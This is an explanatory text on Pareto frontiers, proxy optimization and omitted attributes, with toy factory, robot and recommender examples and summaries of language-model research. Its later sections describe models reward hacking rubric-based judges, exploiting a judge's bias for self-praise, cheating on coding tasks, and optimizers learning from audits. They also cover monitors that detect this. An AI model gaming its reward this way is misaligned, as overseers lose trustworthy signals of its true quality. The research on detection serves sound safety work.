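An adjustment can improve two attributes at once unless one gradient is zero or the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With three or more attributes, checking them in pairs isn't enough. For example, if three gradients have equal length and are 120° apart, each pair of attributes can be improved together, but the gradients add up to zero, so no adjustment improves all three.

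The general condition is that some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

α₁∇a₁ + α₂∇a₂ + … + αₖ∇aₖ = 0,

where the weights α are not negative and add up to 1. Mathematicians call such a point *Pareto-stationary*. For any small adjustment, the weighted average of its effects on the attributes is then also zero, so the effects can't all be positive.

*Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) turns this condition into a method for improving several attributes together. The method finds the shortest weighted average of the attributes' gradients, w. If w is zero, the system is Pareto-stationary. Otherwise, a small step of h times w raises every attribute by at least about h‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

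Lei, Gong and Yang (2025), in *A two-stage search algorithm for constrained multi-gradient descent*, give a short proof based on the fact that the dot product of w with every gradient is at least ‖w‖². If one gradient had a smaller dot product, shifting a little weight to it would make the average shorter, which contradicts the choice of w.

In the nail factory with two settings, the gradients were (3, 1) for boxes of nails and (0.2, −0.4) for strength. The shortest average puts all the weight on strength, so w is (0.2, −0.4), which means more maintenance and slower machines. A small step in this direction raises both attributes by 0.2h. When extra maintenance no longer helps, the gradients are (0, 1) and (0, −0.4). Weights of 2/7 and 5/7 then make the average zero, and each additional box reduces strength by 0.4 points.

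Désidéri's earlier report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, describes the two regimes in almost the same terms. Optimization begins with a "cooperative" phase, in which all the criteria improve. Any optimization after the design reaches the Pareto set is "competitive".

#### A zero can be misleading

The test considers only small adjustments. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but the reverse holds only under extra conditions, such as when every objective is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A factory where no small change helps could still make more and stronger nails with a completely different layout.

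Conflicts between gradients are local too. *Dual Optimal* (2026), which trains a language model to meet several requirements for its personality, notes that a conflict at one point in training doesn't mean the gradients conflict everywhere.

The shortest average is also zero if any single gradient is zero. Suppose neither setting affects the color of the nails. The method can then put all the weight on color and stop, even though the factory could still make more and stronger nails. Ta (2024) points out that the standard method can stop at such *weakly* Pareto-optimal points, and that this is common when several agents learn together. A list of omitted attributes may well include some that the settings hardly affect, so it's best to leave those out and repeat the test.

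#### Noise can create the appearance of slack

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient for a customer's task with the gradient for keeping a language model safe. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.02 when the customer's data contained no harmful examples and −0.16 when all the examples were harmful. The paper calls any negative cosine a conflict, because following the task gradient alone would make the model less safe. But a cosine of −0.16 is an angle of about 99°, well short of opposite, so if the measurement is accurate, some adjustment would have improved both task performance and safety.

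Gradient estimates may be inaccurate because researchers compute them from a limited number of examples. Suppose that two true gradients point in opposite directions, but the random error in each estimate is three times as long as the gradient. In a model with many parameters, the errors will be nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true gradients. The measured cosine will then be about −0.1 instead of −1. The shortest average should be zero, but it will be about twice as long as either true gradient, so the system will appear to have plenty of slack when it has none.

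Fernando and colleagues show that noise in the gradients also biases the weights, even if the noise averages to zero. In a simple example with two objectives, three methods that used noisy gradients failed to reach the frontier from some starting points. Their method keeps a running average of each gradient, which removes much of the noise.

A better check is to make the adjustment and measure the attributes again on new data. Yi and colleagues did something close to this. They removed the part of each task update that opposed the safety gradient, then trained the model on data in which a quarter of the examples were harmful.

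| Training method | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.8% | 94.0% |
| With the opposing part removed | 4.2% | 93.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore sacrificed a lot of safety for almost no gain in accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the safer method also trained on 100 safety examples. But it shows that the model could be much safer at nearly the same accuracy, which the cosines alone could not show.

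#### Constraints change the condition

The test can give the wrong answer if it ignores a constraint. Suppose the warehouse robot has no idle time left, and the two attributes are the share of its time it spends moving parcels and the share it spends inspecting them. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the shortest average is (0.5, 0.5). A step in that direction would increase both shares, which is impossible.

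With a constraint, the weighted average at the frontier can be nonzero if it points straight out of the feasible set, as (0.5, 0.5) does here. If several constraints apply at once, it has to be a combination of their outward directions.

Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, proposed a separate method for constrained problems, which searches the feasible steps for the one that most improves whichever attribute gains least. Lei and colleagues show why a separate method is necessary. If we keep Désidéri's method but allow only averages that lead to a feasible step, we can harm one attribute even when a feasible step would improve them all.

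This matters less for many neural networks, whose parameters can usually take any value. A limit on answer length, for example, already affects the gradient of accuracy if the calculation includes answers that the limit cuts off.

### Adding a little of the shared resource

If the kitchen with 480 minutes makes only 15 meals of quality 4, it has three hours to spare, and another 20 minutes would improve nothing. But if it is already making 24 meals of that quality, the extra 20 minutes would be enough for a 25th.

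This is an example of *complementary slackness*, a standard result in optimization. Let μ be the value of one more minute to a system that is already making the best use of its time. Then

μ × (minutes available − minutes used) = 0.

A system that hasn't used all its cooking time gains nothing from another minute. So if an extra 20 minutes improves nothing, cooking time probably wasn't the binding constraint.

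Something else may still have been scarce, such as oven space. The cooks might also need a week to find a use for the extra time. The owner would have to test each resource that could plausibly be scarce, and wait long enough for the cooks to adapt.

If something does improve, the resource is scarce, but the system may still have slack, because the equation assumes that the system already makes the best use of that resource. For example, more wire would let the nail factory with the 12-centimeter mold make more nails, even though its real problem is the mold.

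Language models provide a similar example. Yang and Armour limited the length of each answer and counted it as wrong if the limit cut off the final result. Raising the limit improved some scores substantially, at up to 6.1 times the energy, so the original limit had been lowering those scores. Yet 36 of the 42 configurations with reasoning switched on were off the energy frontier in the main comparison, so a system can waste energy even when it has too few tokens.

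Measuring the proxy and the omitted attributes separately is also important. When the recommender reaches the proxy's maximum, ad revenue and engagement quality are each 7.07, while diversity and well-being are zero. If the limit on the sum of squares rises from 100 to 110, the optimizer raises the first two to 7.42 and leaves the others at zero. An observer who measured only diversity would wrongly conclude that the resource wasn't scarce.

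Taking away a little of the resource can be more informative. The kitchen making 15 meals could lose 180 minutes before the meals changed, which shows how much slack it has. This could also reveal uses that nobody had counted. If the cooks were using that time to teach an apprentice, the lessons would suffer first, though this would show only if someone was measuring them.

### Following one system as the proxy rises

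Developers usually save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. They can measure several attributes of each checkpoint and plot them against one another. If both the proxy and an omitted attribute rise from one checkpoint to the next, the earlier checkpoint had slack in those two attributes. If the proxy later rises while the omitted attribute falls, the model may have reached the frontier.

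A plot of ad revenue against diversity would immediately distinguish the two recommenders that were hard to tell apart by their true value, because only the one that started on the frontier loses diversity from the beginning.

But a fall in the omitted attribute does not prove that the system is on the frontier, because the optimizer may be lowering it unnecessarily. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that can run code or search for information. It plotted checkpoints by accuracy and by tool efficiency, meaning how sparingly the model used its tools. When training rewarded only accuracy, accuracy rose and tool efficiency dropped sharply, as if the model were moving along a frontier.

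Their own method, ParetoPO, showed that it wasn't. ParetoPO compares several attempts at the same problem and favors those that no other attempt beats on both accuracy and tool efficiency. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems.

| Training method | Accuracy | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only (ToRL) | 82.2% | 2.2 |
| Accuracy and fewer calls (OTC) | 81.0% | 1.5 |
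| ParetoPO | 84.6% | 1.2 |

ParetoPO made fewer tool calls and was more accurate than both of the other models, so neither of them was on the frontier. From the first two rows alone, we might have concluded that fewer tool calls meant lower accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary calls add noise and make solutions longer, so removing them can also improve accuracy.

The same thing happened with questions that required a search engine. Training a smaller model for accuracy alone raised the number of searches per question from about 1.5 to more than 2.5. ParetoPO reduced the number to about 0.9 and reached higher accuracy.

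ParetoPO did seem to face a trade-off of its own. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model several times, each time splitting the weight differently between accuracy and tool efficiency.

| Weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 78.2% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 79.2% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 78.7% | 1.1 |

Between 0.6 and 0.9 calls, greater accuracy required more calls. Beyond 0.9, extra calls brought no benefit. The drop from 80.0% to 78.7% is six or seven problems out of 500, so it could be chance, but the rise from 71.5% is much too large to be chance.

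These results are the best that ParetoPO achieved, and another method might do better, just as ParetoPO did better than the others. An apparent frontier becomes more convincing as more methods fail to get past it.

The frontier may also move during the period of observation. Training uses up slack if the feasible set includes everything a network could learn, but it moves the frontier if the set includes only what the network can do with its present parameters. For groups of systems, the *Malmquist index* separates catching up with the frontier from movement of the frontier. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* used this index to study the market for language models and found that movement of the frontier was the main source of improvement in every period, though this result also relies on prices.

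### Why a correlation between systems can mislead

The research on factories showed that comparing different systems at one point in time can miss trade-offs, because some systems are better run than others. In 1986, the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong worked out the conditions under which such a comparison will hide a trade-off.

In their model, each animal acquires an amount R of some resource, such as food. It allocates a share p to one trait and the rest to another:

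x = pR

y = (1 − p)R.

Every animal faces a strict trade-off, because one more unit of x means one less of y. But animals with more food can have more of both.

Suppose that p and R vary independently, with means p̄ and R̄ and standard deviations σₚ and σ_R. Then

covariance of x and y = p̄(1 − p̄)σ_R² − σₚ²(R̄² + σ_R²).

The first term reflects differences in how much the animals acquire and raises the covariance, while the second reflects differences in how they allocate what they acquire and lowers it. With a mean R of 10, a mean p of 0.5 and a standard deviation of p of 0.1, the covariance depends on how much R varies.

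| Standard deviation of R | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 − 1.09 = +1.16 | +0.35 |
| 1 | 0.25 − 1.01 = −0.76 | −0.60 |

The sign changes when the standard deviation of R is about 2.04, although the trade-off is the same throughout. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* summarizes the rule: the trade-off is visible only when allocation varies more than acquisition.

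Biologists often find positive correlations where they expected trade-offs. In *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality*, Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth (2024) found that burying beetles that cared for their young for longer also tended to live longer afterwards, even though care takes energy and so might be expected to shorten their lives. The researchers concluded that some parents had probably acquired more resources to begin with. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because they had no measure of those resources apart from body size.

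A negative correlation doesn't prove that systems are on the frontier, either. Suppose every animal in the second row of the table wastes a fifth of its food and divides the rest as before. Both traits shrink by a fifth, and the covariance changes from −0.76 to −0.49. The correlation is still −0.60, but every animal could have more of both traits. Sarmiento and Shukla (2011), in *Zero-sum and frontier trade-offs*, similarly argue that correlations alone are not enough to identify the trade-offs that appear at a frontier in factories.

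Following one system over time, as the airline studies did, removes differences between systems but not changes in each system's resources. If R rises from 10 to 12 while p rises from 0.5 to 0.55, x rises from 5 to 6.6 and y from 5 to 5.4, even though the system never had any slack.

One can tell which regime a system is in by holding the resource fixed and changing only how the system divides it. *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* concludes that only experiments could unequivocally expose trade-offs between animals' traits. Such experiments are easier with language models than with animals, since developers can train copies of the same model on the same budget and change only the weight given to each attribute.

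## What can be done when the omitted attributes cannot be measured?

Nobody can tell from the proxy alone whether an unmeasured attribute is rising or falling. The methods below therefore either assume something about that attribute or have someone check it occasionally. The assumption can be fairly weak, such as a limit on how far the proxy differs from what people want, but it has to be based on something other than the proxy's history.

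### The same proxy history can hide opposite results

Suppose two copies of the nail factory raise output in different ways. Each month, one adds 20 minutes of weekly maintenance, which makes its nails stronger, and the other speeds up its machines by a notch, which makes its nails weaker. Either change adds one box of nails a day.

| Month | Boxes added, either factory | Strength, with more maintenance | Strength, with faster machines |
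|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.07 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.13 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |

Planners who see only the number of boxes can't tell which factory they are running. More months of data wouldn't help, because the two factories' records would still be identical. But if the planners knew that the machines could not run any faster, they could conclude from the same record that the nails had become stronger.

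Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar ambiguity in real training runs. They trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward was an AI judge's score of each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question. A panel of three stronger AI judges also scored the answers, but its scores did not affect training.

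The reward peaked at or near the end of all four runs. With a reliable training judge, the panel's scores kept rising too, but with a weak one they peaked partway through. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Developers usually watch the KL divergence as well as the reward, but *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the two curves together don't reveal such a decline.

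### A stopping rule based on one assumption

Karwowski and colleagues showed how much a single assumption can achieve. Suppose designers believe that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the agent's path makes an angle φ with the proxy, the true reward could be as much as φ + θ away from the path. It could therefore be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to

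proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × length of the proxy vector.

The rule is to stop as soon as this holds. (The pseudocode printed in the paper appears to reverse the inequality. The version here follows the paper's Corollary 1.)

For the warehouse robot with the overheating scanner, the proxy vector is (2, 1), its length is 2.24, and the angle is 36.9°. The threshold is therefore 0.6 × 2.24, or 1.34.

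| Stretch of the path | Proxy gain per unit of movement | What the rule recommends | True reward at the end of the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 2.24 | Continue | 1.1 |
| Along the scanner limit | 2 | Continue | 1.3 |
| Along the frontier | 0.71 | Stop | 1.0, if the robot continued |

The robot passes the harmless scanner limit and stops at the frontier, where the true reward is highest. It does this without anyone having to measure the true reward.

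The designers don't need to know the angle exactly. Any bound between about 18° and 63° would have stopped this robot at the same point. With a bound of 70° it would have stopped at the scanner limit, with a true reward of 1.1. With a bound of 10° it would never have stopped, and the true reward would have fallen to 1.0. Karwowski and colleagues point out that, in general, a bound that is too large only makes the agent stop earlier than necessary, but with a bound smaller than the real angle, the rule may offer no protection.

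If designers know only that the angle is at most 90°, the threshold equals the length of the proxy vector. The rule then lets the agent cross the interior but stops it at the first boundary that changes its direction, even if that boundary is not part of the frontier.

### What the stopping rule costs

Now suppose again that people care only about moving parcels. This true reward also lies within the bound of 36.9°. The robot takes the same path and produces the same proxy history, but continuing along the frontier would raise the true reward from 0.7 to 1. The rule still stops the robot, because people might have cared about inspection instead.

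In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, this caution prevented every fall in the true reward but often meant missing large gains. The table shows these losses for one of their two training methods, and the other gave similar results.

| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
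| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

Without the rule, the true reward fell in fewer than a fifth of cases, so the rule was usually not needed to prevent a loss. The researchers recommend it mainly when avoiding a loss is essential.

Designers also need a way to set the bound. If the proxy is a learned reward model, they may be able to estimate the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, much as they can use the amount of preference data to set a KL budget. Otherwise, they can ask experts to evaluate some of the agent's behavior directly. Either way, the rule reduces how often people must examine the true reward, but they still need some information about it to set the bound.

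An appendix to the paper describes a way to recover the lost reward. Each time the rule stops training, experts provide more information about what they want, which the designers use to improve the proxy and reduce the bound before training continues. If the experts' information can be made accurate enough, the agent eventually reaches the best policy for the true reward. The warehouse robot's designers would not have to ask how much inspection matters until the robot had no idle time left.

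### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a suitable proxy is safe if the robot can't change the omitted attributes. In the post recommender, this restriction makes the robot stop at the frontier. If diversity and well-being both start at 2, the true value ends at 17.56, the highest point on the robot's unrestricted path, instead of falling back to 14.14. If both start at 7, there is no slack, and the true value stays at 16 because the robot can't make the trades that would have raised it to 20.

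For this to work, people only need to know that diversity has not changed, not how its value compares with that of ad revenue. But that is still hard if nobody can measure diversity, and harder if nobody has thought of it. Some researchers have tried to limit a robot's effect on the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

It may be easier to hold constant the settings that affect an attribute than the attribute itself. The kitchen's owner could forbid the cooks to change the recipes or the time they spend on each meal. The cooks could still increase their output from 15 meals to 24, and the owner would not need to taste the food to check that they were following the rule.

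The optimizer determines whether the restriction is necessary while there is slack. An efficient robot leaves the omitted attributes alone until it reaches the frontier, so it needs no restriction before then. The cooks who rush every meal and go home early need one from the first day. An owner who can't measure quality won't know whether their cooks are efficient or rushing, which is a good reason to impose the restriction from the start.

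Holding an attribute fixed also prevents it from improving. The nail factory with the oversized mold would not be allowed to shrink the mold, even though a smaller one would make more and better nails. A rule that the attribute must not get worse would avoid this problem, but someone would need to know which changes were improvements.

### Changing the proxy as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep replacing the proxy. At each review, people choose for the new proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which add the most true value per unit of the shared resource. An efficient robot may then take resources from the other attributes, but near the current state this raises the true value, because the resources add more value where they go than where they came from.

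When diversity and well-being start at 7 and ad revenue and engagement quality start at 1, the latter two are the right proxy until all four attributes reach 5. At that point the sensitivities are equal and the true value is 20, so people should switch the robot off.

The guarantee covers only a limited region around the state in which people chose the proxy. If the robot moves at a speed of at most ε and people review it at intervals of δ, it can travel at most εδ between reviews. This distance must be short enough to keep the robot inside the region, so a faster robot needs more frequent reviews.

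A late review does little damage near the peak. If people let the recommender's proxy rise from 10 to 12 before checking, the true value falls only from 20 to 19.48. Letting the proxy rise from 12 to 14 lowers the true value by another 3.48.

In this model, people see the level of every attribute at each review, including the omitted ones. They also need to know which attributes have the highest sensitivities, but not the exact values. The method is therefore useful when an attribute is impractical to include in the proxy, but not when nobody can observe it.

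While there is slack, an efficient robot can't lower the true value, so people don't need to update the proxy to prevent harm. They may still want to, because the proxy determines how the slack is used. If diversity and well-being start at 2 and people keep switching the proxy to whichever attributes are lowest, all four can reach 5, for a true value of 20 instead of the 17.56 that the original proxy allows.

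Developers of language models already do something similar. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of training in which a new reward model replaced the old one, using a gold model to represent the true reward. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original language model was most robust, though it left less room for optimization.

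More recent methods change the proxy within a single run. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric using the model's latest answers, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria during training. Revising the rubric can add a missing attribute if it shows up in the answers, while hiding criteria only varies the emphasis among attributes already listed.

### Occasional audits

Some attributes are too expensive to measure every day but can be audited occasionally. Each audit has to be large enough to detect the change that matters. Suppose the share of nails that pass a strength test falls from 90% to 85%. An inspector who tests 100 nails before and after can't reliably distinguish this fall from chance, because the standard error of the difference is 4.7 percentage points. With 1,000 nails each time, the standard error is 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect the fall.

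Audits also have to be frequent. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, simulated language model training in which 60% of the runs peaked on a held-out score and then declined, while the rest kept improving. Their rule stopped a run after its score fell at two audits in a row, and kept the best saved version. It caught 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the improving ones. Auditing every 5% of the way through training saved 24% of the planned computing time, but auditing every 30% saved less than 1%, because the declining runs peaked more than halfway through, which rarely left time for two falls.

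Random error in the audits made the rule less accurate. For comparison, the declining runs typically lost 0.1 to 0.3 points from their peak.

| Standard deviation of the error | Declining runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 89% | 7% |
| 0.12 | 70% | 14% |

False alarms are hard to avoid when quality has leveled off. If the errors are independent, any three consecutive audits have a one in six chance of coming out in descending order.

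A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off did much worse, catching 38% of the declining runs and stopping 25% of the healthy ones. This was partly because the simulation gave both kinds of run the same kind of loss curve. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their own rule on real training runs.

With enough measurements, developers can track the relationship between the proxy and the true reward directly. Sahoo and Shenk propose calculating the correlation between them over a moving window of recent answers and treating a drop toward zero as a warning. Another of their measures assumes that the two rewards move together during the first 10% of training and uses that period as a baseline. This assumption is risky, because the accuracy of their own legal model had already dropped sharply within that period, so the baseline would have included much of the decline.

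An audit loses its value if the optimizer can learn from it. A factory that knew which nails the inspector would test could strengthen only those. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) derives a limit on how far measured progress on a fixed audit set can exceed true improvement, provided the set stays separate from the training data. Repeatedly releasing the scores weakens this protection, because each score reveals a little about what the audit contains.

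It also helps if auditors sometimes ask a general question instead of working through a list. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong AI judges compare a model trained with the more reliable judge against the original model. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and an audit based on the same rubric would have missed this loss.

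### Detecting the turning point during training

Several recent methods look for signs of a decline without measuring the true reward. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the language model the rubric and had it write answers. They then used the model's own probabilities to compare how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the *self-internalization gap*, shrinks as the model's ordinary answers come to resemble the ones it writes with the rubric in view.

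In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, which makes it a useful check on a weak judge. But with the more reliable judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The gap can be used to detect that a model has stopped getting better at satisfying the rubric, but not that the rubric has left something out.

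Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead look for unusual answers by comparing the reward model's internal representation of each new answer with those of answers from before reinforcement learning. They count an answer as an outlier if it is so far from the others that it would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in the original distribution. A growing share of outliers is a signal to stop training. The method relies on bad answers having unusual representations in the reward model, which was true of the exploits they studied across four language models and 15 datasets. It could miss a gradual loss of some attribute that the reward model hardly represents.

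A survey by Wang and colleagues describes a more direct test of the proxy. Researchers change an answer's formatting and, separately, damage its meaning. If changing the formatting affects the score more than damaging the meaning does, recent gains may not be real. Researchers have to guess which superficial features matter to use this test.

Developers can sometimes predict before a training run when a model will start to cheat. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model on programming tasks, then predicted when at least half of a larger model's answers would be cheating. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five actual runs of the larger model. Using the simulator to choose the order of the training problems also nearly doubled the time before cheating took over. But the simulator learns from examples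 that a detector has labeled as cheating, so it can't predict the loss of an attribute that nobody is checking.

An observer who reads the model's answers may notice a problem that nobody listed in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge known biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. They had an AI agent compare answers from early and late in training and work out when the model began to exploit the bias. The agent saw the questions, answers, rubrics and scores, but was not told what the bias was.

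The monitor found the problem in all six runs. In one run, it placed the start of the self-praise at step 482, while the researchers' reference point was step 478. Its largest error was 82 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the problem in three of the six runs, and showing one of them the proxy score did not help. However, each run had only one planted bias, which was visible in the text. If a recommender gradually made its users lonelier, reading its posts might not reveal the effect.
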